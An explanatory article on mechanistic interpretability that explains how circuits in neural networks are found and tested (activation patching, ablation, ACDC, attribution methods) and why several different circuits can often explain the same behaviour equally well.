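# When circuit explanations can be relied on in AI alignment research

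## What circuits are and how they are found

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers propose is responsible for one of the network's behaviours. The study of circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what trained networks compute and how. Developers design the training process but do not write these computations themselves. Training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, hope to use circuits to explain, predict and change what a model does. A given circuit may not be good enough for these uses, partly because several different circuits can often account for the same behaviour equally well.

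### A network as a graph

A neural network turns an input into an output through many small components. Each takes in numbers, does some arithmetic and passes on the result, called its activation. One can draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections that carry outputs between them as edges. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of such a graph. The researchers studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Their nodes were features, which are directions in a layer's activations, often single neurons, that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve at a certain angle. The weights between features showed them how the network builds curve detectors out of simpler line and curve detectors. They used that understanding to set the weights of substitute curve detectors by hand, and the substitutes behaved much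 like the originals. Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and a connection between two such neurons has no single meaning.

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Attention heads move information between tokens by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) process the information at each token separately. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last token into a logit, a raw score, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

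Every component adds its output to the stream, so each component's input is the sum of all the outputs before it. The graph therefore has an edge from every component to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that remains the usual test case, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in it.

A circuit is a small subset of these nodes and edges, and researchers who present one usually make two claims about it. The first is about location: the computation behind the behaviour happens in this subset, and the rest of the network matters little. The second is about the algorithm: these components carry out certain steps, which a person can state. A researcher can establish the location without knowing the algorithm, and most automatic methods go no further than that. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues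 (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore treat breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do and testing the descriptions as separate steps.

### The indirect object task

The best-known circuit in a language model handles sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification and generated sentences for it from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

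The claimed algorithm has three steps: find the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit claimed to implement it consists of 26 attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, where they steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The other four groups are smaller or more unusual, and include Backup Name Mover Heads, which do the copying only when someone disables the regular Name Mover Heads.

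The evidence for the copying step is good. Wang and colleagues computed what a Name Mover Head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Other parts of the explanation have less support. They did not study the MLP layers, so the circuit explains only the attention heads, even though the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first are disabled.

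### Activation patching

Most of this evidence comes from activation patching, which copies a component's activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another. In the running example, this requires three runs of the model.

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the example sentence about Mary and John unchanged. The logit difference strongly favours "Mary".
2. **Corrupted run.** The model reads the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Sally". No name occurs twice now, so "Mary" and "John" come out about equally likely and the logit difference falls to around zero. The researcher saves every activation.
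3. **Patched run.** The model reads the clean sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one head with the value saved from the corrupted run. All later layers compute as usual on the altered stream.

If the logit difference drops in the patched run, that head carried information about the repetition, and the model was using it. If the logit difference doesn't change, either the head was irrelevant or another part of the model compensated for it. The researcher repeats the third run for each remaining head.

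Researchers can also patch activations from the clean run into the corrupted one to see which components restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising and the version above noising. The two methods can find different components. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, noising either one breaks it, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, noising A alone doesn't break the behaviour, because B still works. Denoising is more useful in this case, because denoising either one restores the behaviour. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are roughly an example of this second case.

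Denoising can also mislead. A late component's clean activation was computed from clean inputs, so restoring it can restore the behaviour even though the component performs only the last step of the computation.

The corrupted prompt also decides what the experiment can find, since patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. For the running example, Heimersheim and Nanda's advice comes out like this:

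| Names in the corrupted sentence | What changed | What patching can then locate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and John … John | one name's identity | where the model represents the names |
| Mary and John … Mary | who gives and who receives | the identity and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Sally | no name repeats | whatever depends on the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | every name, and no name repeats | all the components relevant to the task |

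A component that merely registers "the next word is a name" stays invisible in all four cases, because that fact never changes.

Ordinary patching also mixes direct and indirect effects, because changing one head alters everything downstream. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which sends the replaced activation only along chosen paths, such as from one head directly to the logits or to another head.

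### Ablation: zero, mean and resample

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with another value, because later layers still require a value there. Researchers commonly choose the replacement in one of three ways.

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, which is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, in which case zeroing the head disturbs them even if its information is useless for the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

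Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over the task's own sentences would have kept the fact that a name is repeated, which the circuit is supposed to work out. They averaged separately for each template to preserve the grammatical role of each position.

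Resample ablation, the same operation as noising, replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, typically the matched corrupted prompt. Its advantage is that each activation is one the model actually produces, though the mixture of activations from two inputs may still be unusual.

These are three different experiments with the same name, and which one researchers choose can change which circuit a search finds, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

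### Methods of circuit discovery

Nearly all discovery methods take the model's graph, a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour, matched corrupted prompts, and a measure of how well the behaviour survives. They return a list of nodes or edges. Attribution graphs, described last in this group, are the exception and differ in both their inputs and their output.

**Manual patching.** Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They path-patched every head's direct route to the logits and found three heads, the Name Movers, whose corruption greatly reduced the logit difference. They then found four heads that influence where the Name Movers attend, the S-Inhibition Heads, and four more that feed into those. At every stage they examined what the new heads attend to and designed tests of their supposed function. The result is a labelled diagram that shows both the circuit's location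 and its algorithm. Producing it took many hours of skilled labour for one behaviour in one small model.

**ACDC.** *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the patching and left the interpretation to people. Its algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), also takes a threshold τ as input. It starts with the whole graph and works from the output towards the input. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the value each edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the reduced graph's predictions have moved from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. If cutting the edge adds less than τ to the divergence, the algorithm removes the edge permanently,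 so a higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already found all 68. ACDC searches greedily, judging each edge given the cuts it has already made, and in one of their experiments the order of the cuts changed the result. It is also slow because it runs the model separately for every edge, and CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters, has 3.88 million edges (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*).

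**Gradient attribution.** Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the effect of all those patches at once. If an edge carries the value *e* on the clean prompt and *e′* on the corrupted one, and *L* is the measure of behaviour, then

score = | (*e′* − *e*) · ∂*L*/∂*e* |

The derivative gives the rate at which *L* responds to a small change in the edge, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant all the way to the corrupted value. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield scores for every edge, and the method keeps the *k* edges with the highest scores. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that EAP recovered manually found circuits better than ACDC on average over three tasks. However, on the one task where they compared the scores with real patching effects, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27).

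A straight-line estimate is most misleading where the curve is flat at the clean value, because the derivative there is zero and the edge looks useless even if a full patch would have a large effect. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, averages the derivative over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, five in their experiments. They judged the resulting circuits by faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains when every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted activations. On many tasks, EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than EAP circuits, although both overlapped heavily with circuits found by direct intervention. This suggests that resemblance to a known circuit is weak evidence that a new one works.

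Edge Pruning, a method from Bhaskar and colleagues, uses training to choose which edges to keep. It gives every edge a mask value *z* between 0 and 1, and the later component receives *z* times the clean activation plus (1 − *z*) times the corrupted one. Training adjusts only the *z* values, not the model's weights, to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing most of the values to zero. At the end, the method rounds each *z* to 0 or 1. Because the values are trained together, the method can take account of combinations of edges that one-at-a-time scores miss. On a version of the indirect object task with 30 templates, its circuit matched the full model as closely as the next-best method's did, with 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, it found circuits that contain 0.04% of the model's edges and match the full model's performance on simple Boolean expressions.

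Masks can also apply to nodes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that learned node masks gave much smaller circuits than attribution scores did. Its masks minimise the task error plus the number of nodes kept, whereas Edge Pruning minimises the distance from the full model's predictions. The difference matters because a subnetwork can do a task well without reproducing the full model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

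**Attribution graphs.** Heads and MLP layers each take part in many unrelated behaviours, which limits how much a circuit built from them can explain. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use finer units, the features of a transcoder, which is a separate network trained to imitate the input-output behaviour of the MLP layers. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

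The input to the next stage is a single prompt. The researchers swap the MLPs for the transcoder and add an error term wherever the imitation is off. They also freeze the attention patterns, that is, how much each head draws from each token, at their values on that prompt. The patched-up substitute now gives exactly the model's output, but only there: as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the error terms belong to one input. With everything else frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and the edge between them has the strength

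*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the activation of the source feature and *w* is the total weight of the direct paths to the target. Pruning typically cuts the nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The output is a map of how the prompt's tokens, the features and the final prediction influence one another.

Such a map describes a substitute model, which is far from perfect without the error terms. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the substitute made the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. Because attention is frozen, the map also shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. In the indirect object circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, so this kind of map would miss the central step.

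### Sufficiency, necessity and completeness

Once a method has returned a circuit, there are several things one might want to be true of it.

A circuit is **sufficient** if it produces the behaviour with the rest of the network ablated. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all attention heads outside their circuit and obtained a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit alone reaches 87% of the model's performance. They call this measure faithfulness.

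A circuit is **necessary** if the behaviour fails when one ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. Components can matter in normal operation without being necessary in this sense. For example, the Name Mover Heads have the largest direct effect on the right answer, but when Wang and colleagues disabled all of them at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

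**Completeness** means that the rest of the network cannot produce the behaviour without the circuit. It is close to necessity, and researchers often test both with the same run. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, for example, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) keep only the edges outside a circuit and record the accuracy of what remains. But completeness is the stronger conclusion. A behaviour may fail after an ablation because the inserted zeros disrupt components that would otherwise have worked. The circuit then looks necessary, even though the network may have another way to produce the answer.

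Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition of completeness: the circuit and the whole model should still perform alike after any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both. When the subset is the entire circuit, this tests whether the rest of the model can do the task by itself. Their circuit passed when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09 in logit difference, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit is therefore largely sufficient but, by this standard, clearly incomplete. Work on attribution graphs uses *completeness* in a third sense, for a score of the graph that is calculated without running the network with the circuit removed. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for instance, reports 0.902 for its transcoder.

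### What alignment researchers want from a circuit

According to Sharkey and colleagues, the field's goals include monitoring models for signs of dangerous cognition, predicting how they will act in unseen situations, and modifying their internal mechanisms. These goals correspond to three uses of a circuit: understanding, prediction and intervention.

Understanding a model's behavior means being able to tell from the circuit what the model computes and why it acts as it does. For the sentence about Mary and John, the explanation is that the model detects a repeated name and suppresses it. Someone checking a model for dangerous reasoning needs this kind of explanation, which requires both the claim about the algorithm and the claim about location.

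To pass a prediction test, an explanation only has to be right about new inputs. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating the right name as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was only 0.4%. The prediction was correct, but the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover. Wang and colleagues also concede that one could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

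Intervening means changing part of a circuit and getting the intended change in behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one pathway for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size pathways had kept the tens digit, and the last digit had become 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, as in 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

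## Counting every circuit in a small network

The discovery methods described so far each return one circuit. If that circuit passes a test such as sufficiency, it can account for the behaviour, but another circuit might pass too. Ruling that out would require testing every possible circuit. Nobody can do this for a language model, but researchers have done it for very small networks and found that many circuits pass.

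### Identifiability

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available kind of data could determine it uniquely. Suppose we can measure only the sum of two numbers, and the sum is 10. The sum is identifiable, but the two numbers are not. They could be 4 and 6 or 3 and 7, and measuring the sum more precisely wouldn't show which.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks. They asked whether only one explanation of a given behaviour passes a given set of tests. If so, that explanation is identifiable under those tests. Their explanations have the two parts introduced earlier, a location and an algorithm, and either can fail to be unique.

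*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a more formal version. It treats an explanation *e* as a simple stand-in for the network that answers questions about it, such as what the output would be if one set a certain neuron to zero. The error of the explanation is

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. The researcher also decides which explanations to consider, for example all circuits in the network. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of these has the lowest error.

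Under this definition, identifiability depends on the network, the questions and the candidate explanations. The same network can have a unique explanation under one set of questions and thousands under another. Asking fewer questions can't improve identifiability if some explanation already answers them all correctly, because that explanation will still pass and others may too.

Several passing explanations are a problem only if they are incompatible, meaning they can't all be right about how the network produces the behaviour. Explanations that differ only in their names for the neurons are compatible. Two explanations are incompatible if they place the same step in different neurons or give the same neurons different jobs. Nested circuits are a milder case, since the larger one may just include parts that do nothing.

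Choosing the smallest circuit does not always break ties, as a simple example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. Suppose a network's output is on whenever pathway A or pathway B is on, and normally both are. A alone, B alone, and the two together are each sufficient. Choosing the smallest circuit eliminates the pair but leaves A and B tied, and since they play identical roles, no general preference for simple explanations can decide between them. Switching the pathways off separately and then together would reveal that the network has both, so the paper recommends richer interventions for cases like this one.

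### Listing the circuits for XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Méloux and colleagues trained small multilayer perceptrons to compute XOR, then listed the possible explanations of what the networks had learned.

Counting every circuit is possible because the network is small. Each edge is either kept in a circuit or left out, so a network with *n* edges has 2ⁿ possible circuits. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of three neurons each and one output has 18 edges and therefore 262,144 possible circuits, which a computer can check quickly. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and its number of possible circuits is nearly 9,800 digits long. In pre-trained language models, exhaustive testing is realistic only for a small part chosen in advance. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits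 Unique and Transferable?* (2026), for instance, tests every subset of one group of neurons.

Méloux and colleagues ran four searches. Two follow the usual order in circuit research, first finding a circuit and then working out what algorithm it implements. The other two start with an algorithm and look for it in the network.

The first search ran every circuit by itself and computed its circuit error, which measures how badly the circuit replicates the network's behaviour. A circuit passed only if its error was zero. This strictly tests whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but not whether it is necessary. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error in their example network.

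The second search took each of these circuits and tried to read it as a set of logic gates, such as AND (1 if both inputs are 1) and OR (1 if at least one is). A neuron's activation can take many values, so an interpretation has to specify which values count as 0 and which as 1. There is often more than one way to do this. Suppose a neuron has these activations:

| Inputs | Activation | Reading if values above 0.3 count as 1 | Reading if values above 0.7 count as 1 |
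|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower cut-off the neuron is an OR gate, and with the higher one it is an AND gate. A circuit can compute XOR by checking that OR is true and AND is false. If the circuit has a second neuron that also takes low, middle and high values on these inputs, we can call either neuron OR and the other AND. Both descriptions fit every activation, but they differ on what each neuron does.

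In this search, an interpretation was valid if the gates it assigned to the neurons matched what the neurons compute throughout the circuit. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. How many of these differ in substance depends on what one counts as relabelling. Even when everyone agrees on the circuit, the ambiguity about how to interpret it remains, so better circuit discovery wouldn't remove it.

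### Starting from the algorithm

The other two searches begin with a candidate algorithm. Several algorithms compute XOR, each with different intermediate results. One computes "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1" and combines them. Another computes "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1" and checks whether either holds. If a network uses one of these algorithms, that algorithm's intermediate results should be somewhere in the activations.

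A mapping assigns each intermediate variable of the algorithm to particular neurons in the network. To test the mapping, a researcher uses interchange interventions, which are activation patching done on the network and the algorithm in parallel. The researcher runs both on two inputs, called the base and the source. Then the researcher reruns both on the base, but sets one of the algorithm's variables to its value from the source run and the matching neurons' activations to their values from that run. If the mapping is right, the network and the algorithm should still give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of these tests in which they do.

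Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, have an example that one can check by hand. The network computes AND with two hidden neurons:

*h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

The output is true if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 for the other three input pairs, so the network is always right. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second input in another, and outputs true if both are 1. The mapping assigns the first variable to *h*₁ and the second to *h*₂.

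When (0, 1) is the base and (1, 0) is the source, swapping in the first variable gives the algorithm 1 from the source and 1 from the base, so its output is true. In the network, the same swap combines *h*₁ = 0.45 from the source with *h*₂ = 0.5 from the base. The total is 0.95, and the output is false.

The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and either of two variables can be swapped, which gives 32 tests. The network and the algorithm give different outputs on six of them, so the IIA is 81.25%. The network reaches 1 only with the help of the two small cross-connections, which the algorithm leaves out. Its ordinary outputs didn't reveal this because they were all correct. After a single training update aimed at the mismatch, Geiger and colleagues had a network with the same behaviour and an IIA of 100%.

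IIA is therefore a harder test than checking outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that it reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. But IIA also depends on which mappings are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted. A sufficiently complicated mapping can perform the computation that the network was supposed to perform, so perfect IIA is evidence for an algorithm only when the mapping is simple enough that the test could have failed.

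Méloux and colleagues used a much more limited set of mappings, small enough to list, and required an IIA of 100%. In the example network, they found 159 perfect mappings for only two candidate algorithms. All were minimal, so the count isn't inflated by mappings with unnecessary neurons. In a second example network, they found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. Of the 56 candidate formulas they tried there, four were valid.

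IIA eliminated 52 of the 56 formulas, but the four that remain give different accounts of the computation, and the test provides no basis for choosing among them. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in larger networks and after changing the training. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that wider hidden layers have more equivalent circuits.

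### From XOR to handwritten digits

One objection is that XOR is too easy a test. It has only four possible inputs, so a circuit passes if it gives the right yes-or-no output for each. A circuit with random outputs would pass one time in 16. Among many thousands of candidates, some could pass by chance while having little to do with how the full network works.

Méloux and colleagues also ran a circuit search on a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Handwritten digits vary a great deal, so a circuit that classifies many of them correctly is unlikely to do so by chance. The result partly answers the objection, because it shows that many valid circuits can also exist for tasks with more than four inputs.

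The two searches covered different sets of candidates, and the count depends on how many candidates there are, so the larger number does not show that the problem gets 38 times worse with images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a network that reads all of them has too many input edges for anyone to list every subset. Researchers can list every subset only for a small part of such a network, and the whole network could contain many more valid circuits.

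The count also doesn't show how different the circuits are. If a network has ten edges that hardly affect the output, keeping or dropping each one turns a single good circuit into 1,024 circuits that explain the computation in essentially the same way. A few thousand circuits could be variations on one mechanism or could include several real alternatives, and researchers have to compare them to find out. MNIST classifiers are also much smaller than language models, where researchers have to look for rival circuits without a complete list.

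### Trying to separate the rivals

The perfect XOR circuits passed only one test, so a stricter set of tests might leave only one circuit. "Which Circuit is it?", a 2026 series of blog posts, tries this on another small network that computes XOR. The researchers again listed every circuit and found many that gave the right answer on all four inputs. Many of these weren't nested, so the larger ones were not just the smaller ones with extra components.

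To keep the comparison manageable, the researchers grouped the circuits by which neurons they include. A group can contain many circuits because the same neurons can be connected in different ways. The researchers represented each group by its most complete circuit and left the choice of connections for later. Two groups, numbered 34 and 44, stood out.

They first compared the circuits with the network using only inputs and outputs. They added noise to the inputs and also tried inputs far outside the normal range, such as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1. A circuit that captures the network's computation should still agree with it under these conditions. Circuits 34 and 44 did about equally well, so the tests didn't separate them. When the researchers repeated the comparison on a network trained without noise, the tests conflicted, with one circuit doing better on noisy inputs and another on the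 distant ones.

*Poking and Editing the Circuits* next changed activations inside the network, which allows two checks. Changing a neuron in the circuit should change the circuit's output and the full network's output in the same way. Changing a neuron outside the circuit should leave the full network's output about the same, because the circuit is supposed to contain everything that matters. The researchers did each check with activations from the normal range and again with extreme ones.

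Circuit 34 followed the full network slightly more closely than circuit 44 under normal-sized changes inside the circuit. Most circuits passed when those changes were extreme, so that test did little to distinguish between them. The neurons' activation function levels off at high and low values, so extreme changes probably push very different circuits onto the same flat part of the curve. Normal-sized changes outside the circuit had little effect on either candidate, and extreme ones made every circuit fail.

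Circuit 34 did best on average across the four conditions, but *Poking and Editing the Circuits* acknowledges that this is a weak basis for choosing it. Every circuit failed in the last condition, and this result is harder to interpret. It shows that the excluded neurons can affect the answer, so the circuit is less separate from the rest of the network than the explanation implies. But the test used activations that the network doesn't normally produce, and a circuit might still be a good explanation of ordinary behaviour.

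### Four scores

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, treats the whole circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its surroundings. As in activation patching, it swaps activations between a clean run and a corrupted one. Patching either the circuit or its surroundings, in either direction, gives four scores.

| Score | Run that the researcher alters | Activations patched in | The circuit scores well if |
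|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | corrupted | the circuit's, from the clean run | the clean output returns |
| Necessity | clean | the circuit's, from the corrupted run | the clean output disappears |
| Completeness | corrupted | the rest of the network's, from the clean run | the clean output does not return |
| Independence | clean | the rest of the network's, from the corrupted run | the clean output remains |

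The first three scores test the properties with the same names in the previous section. Independence is a new score that tests whether the circuit still works when the rest of the network is responding to the wrong input.

On the four XOR inputs, several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency, and several had perfect scores for necessity. Circuit papers report these two properties most often, but here they did not single out one circuit. Circuit 34 had the highest score on both completeness and independence, and no other circuit matched it.

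Sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with corrupted surroundings, and necessity and completeness both combine a corrupted circuit with clean surroundings. The second score in each pair probably adds information because the tests differ in what the researcher copies and what the network recomputes. In the sufficiency test, the researcher copies the circuit's activations from a clean run of the full network, so the copied values already include any contribution from neurons outside the circuit. In the independence test, the researcher overwrites the outside neurons and the circuit has to compute its own activations. If it relied on those neurons, it now receives the wrong inputs and may fail.

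A circuit is incomplete, meaning it has left out something important, if the neurons outside it can restore the right answer while the circuit runs on the corrupted input.

This result is useful for choosing between circuits that are all sufficient, but it comes from one small network. It also ranks the candidates without showing that only one of them is acceptable, since there will usually be a highest score whether or not the network has a single mechanism. The researchers know that the network computes XOR, but they have no independent record of which neurons it "really" uses, so they can't check whether circuit 34 is right.

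The researchers then returned to the choice of connections, which they had put off. Circuit 34 is really a set of neurons, which several circuits connect in different ways. In some pairs of these circuits, neither contains the other. All the circuits had exactly the same four scores.

Circuits with the same neurons but different connections had to tie on this test, because the researcher patches only neuron activations and then runs the full network with all its connections in place. The patches and outputs are the same whichever connections a circuit includes. The test doesn't measure the effect of a circuit's connections, so the tie isn't evidence that they are equally good explanations.

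*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* suggests that methods based on activations may have reached their limit here, and proposes studying the network's weights instead. That conclusion seems premature. Path patching and ACDC also use activations, but they can alter a single edge, so they could distinguish two circuits with the same neurons, at least when the edges that differ between them affect the output.

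## What makes a single circuit more or less likely

The number of explanations that pass the same test varies greatly among small networks. If researchers knew which conditions keep the number low, they could train models under those conditions, or at least know when to be more suspicious of a circuit. Researchers have looked for these conditions in several studies, but some of the results seem to contradict each other, mainly because the studies measured different things.

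### Width

Méloux and colleagues repeated their searches on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to about 910,000 with five, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700. The same trend appears in *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper on small multilayer perceptrons that compute logical functions.

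Some of this growth comes simply from having more edges. In the layout of the earlier XOR example, widening both hidden layers from two neurons to five raises the number of edges from 10 to 40, and the number of possible circuits from 1,024 to about 1.1 trillion. If 15 of the 30 new edges made no difference to the output, they would multiply the number of passing circuits by 32,768, which is more than the 24,000-fold growth in interpretations. The count could therefore grow this much without the network having any new way to compute XOR.

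Idle edges explain the growth in mappings less well. If the perfect mappings in the wider networks, like those in the example network, contain no unnecessary neurons, then the wider networks have more places that hold an algorithm's intermediate results. Those places may still be copies of each other. For example, if three neurons all compute OR, an algorithm that uses OR can be mapped to any of them.

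### One pathway in many circuits

A causal pathway is a set of neurons and connections through which the inputs determine the output. A circuit is whichever neurons and connections a researcher selects. It can contain a whole pathway along with connections that have no effect on the output, so many different circuits can contain the same pathway.

Suppose a network has ten edges, and a circuit passes if it contains at least one complete pathway. The number of passing circuits then depends on what the ten edges do:

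| What the edges do | Circuits that pass | Edges found in every passing circuit |
|---|---|---|
| One pathway of 2 edges; 8 idle edges | 256 | 2 |
| One pathway of 4 edges; 6 idle edges | 64 | 4 |
| Two separate pathways of 4 edges, either of them enough; 2 idle edges | 124 | none |

The lack of a core common to all passing circuits is a better sign of several pathways than the number of passing circuits. The network with the most passing circuits has only one pathway, while the third network has two pathways and fewer than half as many passing circuits. The passing circuits in each of the first two networks share a core, but in the third, a circuit made of one pathway shares nothing with a circuit made of the other.

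Chen and colleagues draw a related distinction for language models. They say a task shows circuit non-uniqueness if two different circuits both perform nearly as well as the full model, and strong non-uniqueness if the two circuits also have a small edge overlap. But circuits that contain idle edges can have a small overlap and still explain the output in the same way. In the first network above, two circuits could both contain the pathway and divide the eight idle edges between them, so that they share only two edges out of ten. Trimming the idle edges before comparing the circuits would show that both rely on the same pathway.

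### Sparsity penalties

If idle and duplicate parts are the problem, training could discourage them. L1 regularisation does this by adding a penalty to the error that training minimises:

total = task error + *λ* × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

Training now penalises every weight, so it shrinks those that don't reduce the task error enough to offset the penalty. A larger *λ* makes the penalty stronger. Orthogonalisation pushes the neurons' weight vectors towards right angles to each other, so the neurons respond to different combinations of inputs and are less likely to duplicate one another.

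*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found only a weak correlation between such methods and circuit uniqueness.

A possible reason is that L1 regularisation can shrink a weight until it hardly matters without removing the edge. An exhaustive search will then still count one circuit with the edge and another without it. The penalty could even raise the count while making the network's real pathway simpler, because it turns edges that did a little into edges that do almost nothing. Deleting the near-zero weights before counting would better test whether sparsity helps. A mild penalty also constrains a model much less than training it with nearly all its weights at exactly zero.

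### Training noise and starting weights

In the comparison of circuits 34 and 44, the first XOR network trained on inputs with substantial random noise (a standard deviation of 0.2) and the second on inputs with almost none (0.001). Noise forces a network to give the right answer in a region around each of the four inputs, not just at the four exact points.

In the network trained with noise, the two leading circuits resembled the full network fairly closely even far from the four inputs. In the other network, the leading circuits behaved very differently from each other once the inputs moved away from 0 and 1. Noise therefore made the competing circuits more alike without eliminating them. This helps prediction, because the choice of circuit matters less, but it makes the right circuit harder to identify. The result is only suggestive, because it comes from one network of each kind.

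A network's random starting weights also matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite research showing that small changes to the starting weights or training settings can lead networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms for modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. So even if a network has only one circuit for a task, that circuit may be the wrong explanation for another network that does the task equally well.

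### More tasks and harder tasks

Méloux and colleagues also trained networks to compute up to four logic gates at once. The more gates a network learned, the fewer explanations they found. This is probably because the same few neurons had to compute more gates, which left fewer neurons unused. A neuron that helps compute several gates also has to produce values that work for all of them.

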